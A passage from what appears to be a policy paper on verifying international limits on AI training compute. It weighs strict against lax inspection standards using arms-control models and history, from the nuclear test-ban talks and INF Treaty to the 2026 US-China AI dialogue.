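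Chips would be even harder to account for than plutonium. Scientists can estimate how much plutonium an old reactor has made by analyzing its materials, but a chip keeps no comparable record of past computations. Monitors who started late would have to rely on sales documents and customs forms, and a government preparing to cheat would have had years to falsify them.

This kind of foreclosure is temporary, at least in principle. AI chips last only a few years, so if states tracked all new production, the untracked stock would gradually become useless. But the remaining chips could do more as the computation needed for a given capability fell. If half of the untracked chips were gone after three years, to take an illustrative figure, and the computation needed fell threefold each year, the other half could carry out more than 13 times as many runs of a given capability as the whole stock could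 at the start.

### Whether monitoring can keep up

Monitoring improves too. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements possible, eventually including the INF Treaty. Before 1991, the IAEA had little to work with beyond its ledgers and declared sites. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

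For AI, Harack and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets. Their five-year forecast for verifying rules about data centres already allows for rapid progress in algorithms, so if they are right, falling computation needs do not make strict verification impossible. Outsiders' access to AI companies is also improving. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, who would test unreleased models.

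States might also gain some time in an emergency. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers measures that governments might install in existing data centres in about a year, though nobody had yet shown that they would work well enough.

Nearly all of these advances help with data centres that monitors already know about, and do much less to find a cluster in an anonymous building. For satellites to keep pace with a threefold yearly fall, the smallest site they could reliably detect would have to shrink from 10 megawatts to 370 kilowatts in three years. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers depend less on the site's size, but a project with 46 chips might employ few people.

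A register of chips has a different advantage, because it can reveal missing chips however they are spread out. If monitors know of every chip that leaves the factory, 370 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they sit in one building or ten. But the register would need to start early, and it would have to become more accurate as the computation needed fell, because smaller clusters leave smaller gaps.

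So would work on secure on-chip monitoring, which would take two to five years to develop. Suppose the parties began only when they learned that the danger was real. At the threefold rate, a run that once took 10,000 chips would take about 1,100 after two years and 41 after five. At the sixfold rate, it would take about 280 after two years, and one or two might be enough after five. A delay of six years, like the one between the discovery in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, would be too long even at the slower rate.

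### What a later tightening could recover

Starting with a lax standard for AI can permanently rule out some later checks, but this affects some parts of a verification standard much more than others. The two governments could start with few inspections of declared data centres and add more later, or start by trusting operators' descriptions of their training runs and later insist on rerunning a sample. They would need each other's consent and some time to install equipment, as the IAEA did, but the lax start would not have destroyed anything they needed. If they had accepted an inspectorate from the beginning, they would be in a better position than the members of the Biological Weapons Convention were.

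If the parties went several years without a register of where chips were, they could probably never reconstruct it completely, and the chips they had missed would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. They might regain control once those chips wore out, but they would first be exposed for several more years, starting just when they had learned that a breakout could be decisive. In the two-period example, that would be most or all of the second period. An agreement with lax inspections but good chip records would therefore be much closer to the case in which the parties can still tighten the standard, while one without records would move closer each year to the case in which they cannot.

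No one knows how fast it would do so. The parties might have a decade to change their minds if the computation needed barely falls, which the estimate by Ho and colleagues does not rule out. They might have only two or three years if it falls sixfold a year and the dangerous capability is not far beyond current models. Governments took longer than that to repair either of the nuclear regimes.

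## Why demanding more verification can prevent agreement

If states would be too slow to tighten a lax standard, they have good reason to insist on a strict one from the start. But the other side must also accept it, and a government that holds out for a strict standard may get no agreement at all. Development would then continue without any verified limit.

### When no level of inspection suits both sides

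Rivals could save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors learn about more than compliance.

Their model has two states, one that could build a new weapon and one that wants to prevent it. In each period the first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in the weapon. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when monitors have access. A state that cheats and fails to hide it loses S, its reward for keeping the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, it has no reason to cheat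 when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k,

where G is what it would gain from having the weapon. The first λ is there because success also gives the cheating away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S = 20, λ = 0.2 and k = 1. If G = 40, the chance of detection has to be at least 19 per cent. If G = 80, it has to be 69 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and they call the maximum the security requirement. There is a maximum because monitors may learn where an army is weak or which factories matter most. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses to allow that much access. If the most access it would allow in the example gave a 50 per cent chance of detection, the two states could agree about the weapon worth 40 but not about the one worth 80, although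 both would be better off with a deal.

Without the security problem, a deal is always possible in the model, even over a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly. Near-perfect monitoring would leave the inspecting state no worse off militarily than it would be without a deal, and would save both sides the cost of competing. With the security problem, a more valuable weapon raises the minimum monitoring the inspecting state needs. Other things being equal, it also lowers the maximum the inspected state will accept, because that state has more to gain by openly expelling the monitors and arming. This is awkward for the irreversibility argument, because a more decisive breakout strengthens the case for strict verification but also makes it harder to find a strict standard that both sides will accept.

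Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove that it had stopped, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of an intelligence agency's data centre could likewise be suspected of breaking an AI agreement even if it had complied.

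Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

The severity of the security problem depends partly on who judges it. INF Treaty negotiators reduced the problem by redesigning the inspections, but Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

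### Where AI computing falls

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform on two scales to examine which technologies make this problem worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might learn.

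| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since the 1970s, satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they improved. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because each could tell what the other's few satellites were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The one agreement reached in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed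 without a system for verifying it.

Nuclear inspections are a poor guide for technologies where close inspection would reveal a lot about a country's armed forces. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need close access, but they learn little about the rest of the country's armed forces. When West German officials worried about nuclear inspections in 1967, they feared industrial espionage in the civilian nuclear industry, not the exposure of their army.

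Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect controls on it to face insurmountable challenges. But they are discussing military applications, where inspectors might need to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose. A limit on training runs would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so monitors would only have to measure the computation and establish that it was training. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and verified the ban without inspectors, but the economic cost might have been too high.

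How distinguishable AI computing is therefore depends on what an agreement limits. Other states could tell from outside whether a large data centre had shut down, but not whether it was training a new model or only running old ones. Daley thinks AI computing "sits uneasily" between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is not.

Civilian and military uses of AI computing are highly integrated, because both can run on the same chips. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. This conflict is likely to grow as armed forces adopt more AI, which is another reason that starting with lax standards could rule out strict ones later. Inspections that a government would tolerate today might reveal too much about its armed forces in five years.

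### Daley's feedback loop

Coe and Vaynman treat the necessary level of monitoring as fixed. Daley argues that in AI verification the demand for assurance can feed on itself:

1. Monitors collect data to check compliance, and the data also reveal other things.
2. The inspected state, fearing espionage, restricts what it will share.
3. The restrictions leave the other side less certain that it is complying.
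4. Politicians and officials whose assent the agreement needs cite this uncertainty and demand a higher standard.
5. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

Even very limited data could reveal a lot. A series of totals alone might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these figures with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when a new model will be ready. They could also store the data and analyse it again in five years with the AI systems available then, so a cautious government has to consider what its rival might later infer.

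AI speeds up the loop because the software that helps monitors spot a forbidden run also helps them infer secrets from innocent data. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder to reach, although most advocates of verification research expect the opposite. Engineers can avoid this problem if they can design instruments that reveal compliance and little else. Daley calls this property "filterability" and regards it as unproven against a hostile state.

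Where the loop ends depends on how strong each link is, which Daley does not estimate. If each demand for access leads to another half as large, the demands add up to twice the first one. If each is larger than the last, the parties never settle on a standard.

### How opponents use real uncertainty

The fourth step draws on *The Politics of Verification*, in which the political scientist Nancy Gallagher traces American debates about nuclear test bans from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. She finds that the prevailing assumptions about verification shaped domestic politics in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant limits.

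Daley illustrates Gallagher's point with a method of hiding nuclear tests. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity sends out a much weaker seismic signal. The effect is real, but a country hiding a test would also need suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity unnoticed and a way to contain the radioactive gases. Opponents of a test ban could assume that all this was easy and argue that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable, while supporters could stress the difficulties and the consequences of being caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, goes further and accuses opponents of delaying a complete ban by misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

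Other disputes suggest that the verification standard often changes with the politics. Krass observes in the SIPRI book that three American administrations gave the SALT agreements excellent reports on compliance, and that Reagan's rejected them on the same evidence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, complained that many Republican senators held New START to a markedly different standard than George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty. That comparison is a little unfair, since START I's inspections were still running when the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty.

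Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is a separate obstacle. They think hawks are hard to satisfy only because inspections intrusive enough to reassure them would usually be too dangerous for the other side. If so, safer inspections would win the hawks over. But if hawks are using verification as a pretext, they will find another objection. Fearon (1998) gives evidence of such pretexts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, noting that American military leaders who objected to SALT I over monitoring often did so because they disliked its terms.

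Opponents of an AI agreement could use the irreversibility argument to block it while claiming to support verification. The argument is that standards should be strict because a single missed violation could be permanent. No verification system can rule out missing one, so opponents could reject any proposed standard as too lax.

### Whether a promise to loosen would help

Supporters of a strict start might hope to win over a reluctant state by promising to loosen the standard later. Fearon's theory of bargaining helps to assess whether this would work. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and they usually disagree about which. In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, though both would prefer either deal to none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

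The more the states care about the future, the longer they hold out, because the better deal would benefit them for years. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is

g / (r[1 + n₁ + n₂ − g]),

where g measures how far apart the two deals are, r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and n₁ and n₂ are the costs to each of going without an agreement. In Fearon's example, g = 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent. The average delay is then a year, and there is a 63 per cent chance of agreement within the first year. If r were 5 per cent, the average delay would be two years.

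Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation are temporary. If both sides knew that strict inspections would end after five years, they would have less to gain by holding out over the details. A fixed end date also limits what inspectors can learn. Vaynman and Volpe consider this one purpose of the 13-year limit in the INF Treaty.

A promise to review the standard later is much weaker. If either government could veto loosening it, both would expect the first terms to last and would bargain accordingly. A review would also require a second negotiation, in which one of them might be stronger. Tingley shows that a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength to its advantage. The other side then has more reason to choose conflict, especially if it cares about the future. A state that feared falling behind in AI could therefore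 doubt that its rival would agree to loosen the standard without asking for something in return.

Fearon's result may not apply here. It assumes that only two deals are possible, but negotiators can compromise on the number of inspections or the size of cluster that monitors must detect. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make any offer, it is theoretically unclear whether caring more about the future causes longer delays. The formula also implies that states settle sooner when going without an agreement is very harmful to them, so two governments that both feared an AI race might not hold out for long.

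The model also gives some support to strict standards. States can enforce an agreement more easily when they can detect and answer violations quickly, and they have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they consider unenforceable. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it did not trust the United States not to use them for spying. Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese. American leaders mostly used disarmament proposals to compete for public opinion. A laxer AI agreement would therefore not always be easier to sign, because one side might judge it worthless.

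### The break-even chance of signature

The two-period example can show how much a lower chance of signature matters. Its numbers are invented, use arbitrary units and estimate nothing about the real world. Let the cost of strict verification, c, be 10 per period. As before, there is a probability of 0.1 that a breakout would be decisive, and a decisive breakout causes a loss of 1000. Without an agreement, suppose that some state has a 0.5 chance in each period of reaching the dangerous capability. The expected losses are:

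- no agreement: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²) × 1000 = 75
- a strict start: 1.1 × 10 = 11
- a lax start that forecloses strictness: 36
- a lax start that the parties can tighten: 20 + 0.08 × 10 = 20.8

Let s be the chance that the other side signs a strict proposal and l the chance that it signs a lax one. If refusal means no agreement, the expected loss from a strict proposal is 11s + 75(1 − s), or 75 − 64s. The expected loss from a lax proposal is 75 − l(75 − lax loss). The strict proposal is therefore better only if

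s/l > (75 − lax loss)/(75 − 11).

With foreclosure, the right-hand side is 39/64, or 61 per cent. If the parties can tighten later, it is 54.2/64, or 85 per cent. Suppose the other side has an 80 per cent chance of signing the lax proposal. Asking for strict terms is then worthwhile if the chance of getting them is above 49 per cent under foreclosure, or above 68 per cent if the parties can tighten later. A signed strict agreement is better than a lax one in both cases, but a much smaller risk of refusal is worth taking when the parties can tighten later.

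The formula assumes that a refusal is final, so it may overstate the risk of proposing strict terms. If asking for strict terms took no time and did not reduce the chance of a lax agreement, a government should always ask for them first, but asking usually takes time. Suppose the other side would certainly sign a lax agreement that rules out strict terms later, but a failed attempt to get strict terms would delay that agreement until the second period. The delay raises the expected loss from 36 to 60, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 49 per cent. If a failed attempt would end the talks altogether, the chance of success would have to be more than 61 per cent.

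States can also take precautions without a treaty, and a government that can protect itself fairly well this way has less to lose by insisting on better terms. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a paper from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), reports that in the 1990s many former advocates of binding arms control decided that voluntary transparency and joint projects to reduce nuclear threats would work faster. If such steps lowered the chance of a breakout without an agreement from 0.5 to 0.3 per period, the loss without an agreement would fall from 75 to 51. The required ratio would drop from 61 to 38 per cent with foreclosure, and from 85 to 76 per cent without it.

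Sometimes verification is not the obstacle to agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. If China or the United States did not want to limit its AI development, weaker inspections would do little to change its mind. The strict and weaker proposals would probably both fail, and the ratio s/l would be close to 1, so a government would lose little by asking for strict terms.

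### Whether a lax agreement is worse than none

All of this assumes that a lax agreement is better than none. Supporters of strict verification can reply that a lax agreement may be worse, because it creates false confidence. Krass warned that too much emphasis on building confidence can make some governments complacent and tempt others to stretch a treaty's limits.

Governments that want an agreement may also avoid noticing violations. *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (Ford 2011) describes a dispute inside the US State Department in 2003 and 2004 over talks with North Korea. The verification bureau, where Ford was a senior official, wanted inspections that could find a hidden uranium programme. The department's regional diplomats worried that such demands would rule out a deal, and Secretary of State Colin Powell let them write the verification plan. By 2007, according to Ford, American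 negotiators were playing down their own government's earlier findings about the uranium programme because those findings made agreement harder, but North Korea still balked.

Ford was on one side of that dispute, but Ford's account also gives an example that favours lax terms. In 1994, the Clinton administration set aside its belief that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons in order to stop it from producing plutonium for many more. Ford concludes that no deal is sometimes better than a bad one, but that there is no general rule for telling when.

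False confidence could make an AI breakout more likely to succeed if governments that trusted the agreement cut back their own intelligence work or explained away suspicious evidence. But this effect would have to be large to make a lax agreement as bad as none. In the example, the chance of a successful breakout would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per period if the lax agreement ruled out stricter verification later. If the parties could still tighten verification after the first period, the chance in that period would have to reach about 0.75.

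A smaller change would be enough if the agreement also made a breakout more likely to be decisive. Rivals that had stopped developing their own systems would start further behind and take longer to respond. If this raised the probability that a breakout would be decisive from 0.1 to 0.21, a lax agreement that ruled out stricter standards later would be no better than none, even if breakouts were no more likely to succeed. If the parties could tighten the agreement later, the probability would have to reach 0.36. Above the relevant threshold, the right-hand side of the break-even formula is negative, so any chance of getting a strict agreement would justify asking for one, even at the risk of getting no deal.

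Rivals could avoid falling so far behind by keeping the ability to restart their AI programmes quickly, but that ability would also help a state that decided to cheat.

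## Cases in which strict demands blocked or won agreement

Past negotiations are a government's best guide to how a rival will respond to strict terms. The usual example of a strict demand that prevented an agreement comes from the 1958–1963 negotiations to ban all nuclear tests. They are commonly said to have failed because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow only three.

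### The test-ban talks

Nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space leave traces, such as radioactive debris, that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly produces seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. Seismologists hoped to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other, pushes it towards some stations and pulls it away from others. But when the signal was weak, background noise hid the first movement, and nobody could rule out a bomb.

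In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be as strong as a five-kiloton explosion and impossible to identify from the network's recordings. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some of these events to look for drilling equipment or radioactivity.

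The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations that October and soon stopped testing while they talked. The experts had relied heavily on a single underground test in Nevada, and in January 1959 the Americans reported that newer tests had produced less distinctive signals. The network would perform only as well on explosions of about 20 kilotons as the experts had expected it to perform on five-kiloton ones. Soviet delegates, who considered the science settled, suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out. American work on hiding explosions in underground cavities made it even harder to agree on the standard.

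The negotiators then haggled over a yearly quota of inspections.

| | American request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, withdrawn in November |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev renewed the offer of two or three inspections, apparently because he believed an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had said this would be enough. Dean denied saying so. Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between the two governments, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections to get a treaty, and that the Americans then made him look foolish by asking for more.

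Neither side had calculated its number, but the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 events a year remained unexplained, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better if they picked the most suspicious events, and worse if they searched the right area and found nothing.

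In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and took less than two weeks to agree on a ban covering the rest. The treaty they signed on 5 August bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspections, because each side could detect those tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests and the Soviet Union almost 500, all underground.

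The nuclear powers narrowed their limits on testing until they could verify them without inspectors. This gave them an option besides strict or lax standards. An AI agreement could do the same by covering only data centres large enough for satellites to find. But developers could then move the forbidden work to smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

A comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty followed in 1996. Any member could request an on-site inspection, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approved it. A network of more than 300 monitoring stations, most of which already operate, would supply much of the evidence. But inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, and it is still not in force because all 44 states named in an annex must first ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed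 but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ban has still had some effect as a norm. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea carried out a known nuclear explosion.

### Whether the inspection gap was the real obstacle

There is a good deal of evidence that the dispute over the number of inspections hid other disagreements. Daley notes that the two sides also differed over inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five inspections would not have been enough for an agreement. American military leaders also wanted to keep testing. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the partial treaty conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a complete ban would have ended. Kennedy's advisers doubted that two-thirds of the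 Senate would approve a comprehensive ban on any terms that Moscow might accept.

American negotiators sometimes used inspections as a pretext. Krass's chapter in the SIPRI book, also called *The politics of verification*, describes a practice that one historian named "onus-shifting", in which a government makes a proposal it expects the other side to refuse, so that the other side takes the blame. During the SALT I talks, President Nixon told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

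But the scientific problem in the test-ban talks was real, and the three powers left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. These were also the tests that the weapons laboratories most wanted to keep. The omission is therefore not strong evidence that inspections were the obstacle, since the treaty would probably have covered the same tests whichever motive was stronger.

Later history suggests that inspections were only part of the obstacle. By 1999 monitoring was far better than in 1963, and the comprehensive test ban treaty allowed inspections that Khrushchev would not have accepted. The US Senate still rejected it, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents complained about verification, but they also argued that the United States might need to test again to keep its weapons reliable.

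If Kennedy had accepted three inspections, the Soviet Union might well have signed, but the Senate might well have refused its consent. This complicates the break-even calculation, which assumes that a lax proposal is more likely to succeed. A treaty needs approval in both capitals, and a laxer standard can make approval more likely in one but less likely in the other.

### The Baruch Plan

Strict terms had failed once before. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations to eliminate them. An International Atomic Development Authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mining onwards, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would hand over its own nuclear activities as each stage of the control system came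 into operation.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons, then work out how to enforce the ban. The talks continued for several years without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of steps as much as about strictness. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission with extensive powers of inspection, but, as Krass points out, it still wanted every nuclear weapon destroyed before the commission began work. Each government was guarding against a loss it could not reverse. If the Americans gave up their bombs and the Soviet Union cheated, the Americans would have lost their lead before finding out. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources and stopped its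 own programme for nothing if it opened its mines and laboratories first and the Americans then kept their bombs. Even if the Americans complied fully, their scientists would still have known how to build a bomb while Soviet scientists were still learning.

More modest inspections probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb ten months earlier, and he was unlikely to favor any proposal that stopped it. Congress was no more likely to give up the American monopoly in return for a promise. The plan's strictness made it easier to refuse, but the parties wanted different outcomes.

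The argument about sequence continued into the test-ban talks, where the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the Americans to hunters quarrelling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass sees some merit in this, because two governments that have committed to a goal have a reason to accept the best verification they can get instead of searching endlessly for a perfect method. An American could reply that there is little point in reaching an agreement that won't last without adequate verification. The two governments did try agreeing on principles first, in a 1961 joint statement on disarmament, but they immediately disagreed about whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed.

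Verifying first, as the United States proposed in 1946, has an advantage for AI that it lacked then. Two states could begin counting chips before either gave up anything it valued, and either could stop if the other refused to go further. But the Soviet objection would still apply, because a state that opened its data centres before agreeing on a limit might reveal a great deal and get no limit in return.

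### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, accepting the kind of inspection it had resisted for forty years. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each country watched the other destroy them. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Political change in Moscow mostly explains why the Soviet Union came to accept on-site inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985, wanted to reform the economy and needed a calmer relationship with the West. In January 1986 he publicly accepted on-site inspection as part of nuclear disarmament. That September, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors visit military exercises on its territory.

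The Soviet Union, too, wanted this limit. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in around ten minutes, and the treaty would remove them. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also restrict American work on missile defence. He was now willing to accept inspections to get the limit he wanted.

In March 1987 the American delegation proposed that inspectors be allowed to go at short notice anywhere they suspected a banned missile might be. Soviet negotiators answered that such a rule would have to cover American bases, private weapons factories and sites in allied countries. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and defence contractors objected to opening their own facilities, and lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution restricts searches of private property. Frank Carlucci, one of Reagan's senior advisers, conceded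 that the idea seemed harder the more officials thought about applying it to the United States. The administration abandoned the proposal in August.

William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had foreseen the difficulty. When asked about Soviet inspectors in American defence plants, he doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. Krass recorded the remark two years before the treaty. The administration had a better reason for retreating than embarrassment, because the two sides had by then agreed to destroy every missile of these types worldwide. Monitors no longer had to count permitted missiles, and any missile they saw after the deadline would be a violation.

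The final treaty confined inspectors to listed sites. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5.

Supporters of a strict start can reasonably cite the INF Treaty as proof that a rival may eventually accept terms it has always refused. It is weaker evidence that American persistence won the concession. The United States had asked for intrusive inspections since 1946, and the Soviet Union accepted them only after its leadership changed. In the meantime, both countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. If an AI agreement had to wait for a comparable change in Beijing or Washington, development would continue without a verified limit, and the capability the parties feared might be developed before they reached an agreement.

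The American retreat also suggests checking whether a government making a strict demand would accept the same treatment, because a standard that neither side would apply to itself is only a bargaining position. An American negotiator who wanted inspectors in any Chinese data centre would have to let Chinese inspectors into data centres that serve American intelligence agencies, and into private companies whose trained models are worth billions of dollars.

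### A comparison of 31 agreements

These cases were chosen because they are well known, and a larger sample might lead to a different conclusion. *Trust but Quantify*, an Uppsala University study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements on a scale of 0 to 100 to find out whether states design stricter verification for more dangerous weapons.

The score combines six features of each agreement:

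- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- how independent the inspectors are of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions on each side's own monitoring, for example by satellite
- how many phases of a weapon's life the rules cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two features have lower weights.

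| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. A weapon's danger seems to matter, but this gap is modest compared with the 45 points between START I and the Seabed Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention scores very low though it covers some of the most dangerous weapons, while the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, scores above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues conclude that the political conditions of the negotiations explain these outliers better than danger does. They attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties to symmetry,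 since each side had the incentive and the ability to demand rigorous verification from the other.

The weights are a matter of judgement, so the researchers published a tool that lets users change them. They produced the study in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and some of the scores are hard to accept as measures of strictness. The Antarctic Treaty scores less than a third as high as the INF Treaty, even though it lets its members' observers enter every station at any time, which is close to what the United States proposed and then dropped in 1987.

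The political explanation is also less well supported than it sounds, because the researchers scored verification but not political conditions and so could not test one against the other. The JCPOA fits poorly with an explanation based on symmetry, since only Iran had to accept nuclear inspections under the deal.

A more serious limitation for the irreversibility argument is that the sample contains only concluded agreements. The high scores of START I and the INF Treaty show that rivals can agree to strict verification. But the sample omits failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan and the comprehensive test ban sought in the early 1960s, so the scores cannot show how often strict demands end in failure.

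Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to AI systems and training data. That is plausible, but a standard that began with what states accept most readily would start out lax on deep access, which matters most for catching a deliberate violator.

### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but are not negotiating a limit on it. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a second summit in Washington in September, they scheduled a session for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements.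 They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the president's preferred term.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compare the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Washington and Moscow agreed to install that link in June 1963, seven weeks before they signed the partial test ban. The U.S.-China channel is less well defined. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation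 and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for a third time in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their approaches still differed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump presented regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in charge of AI. The most specific outcome was Bessent's statement afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. By the end of the month, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

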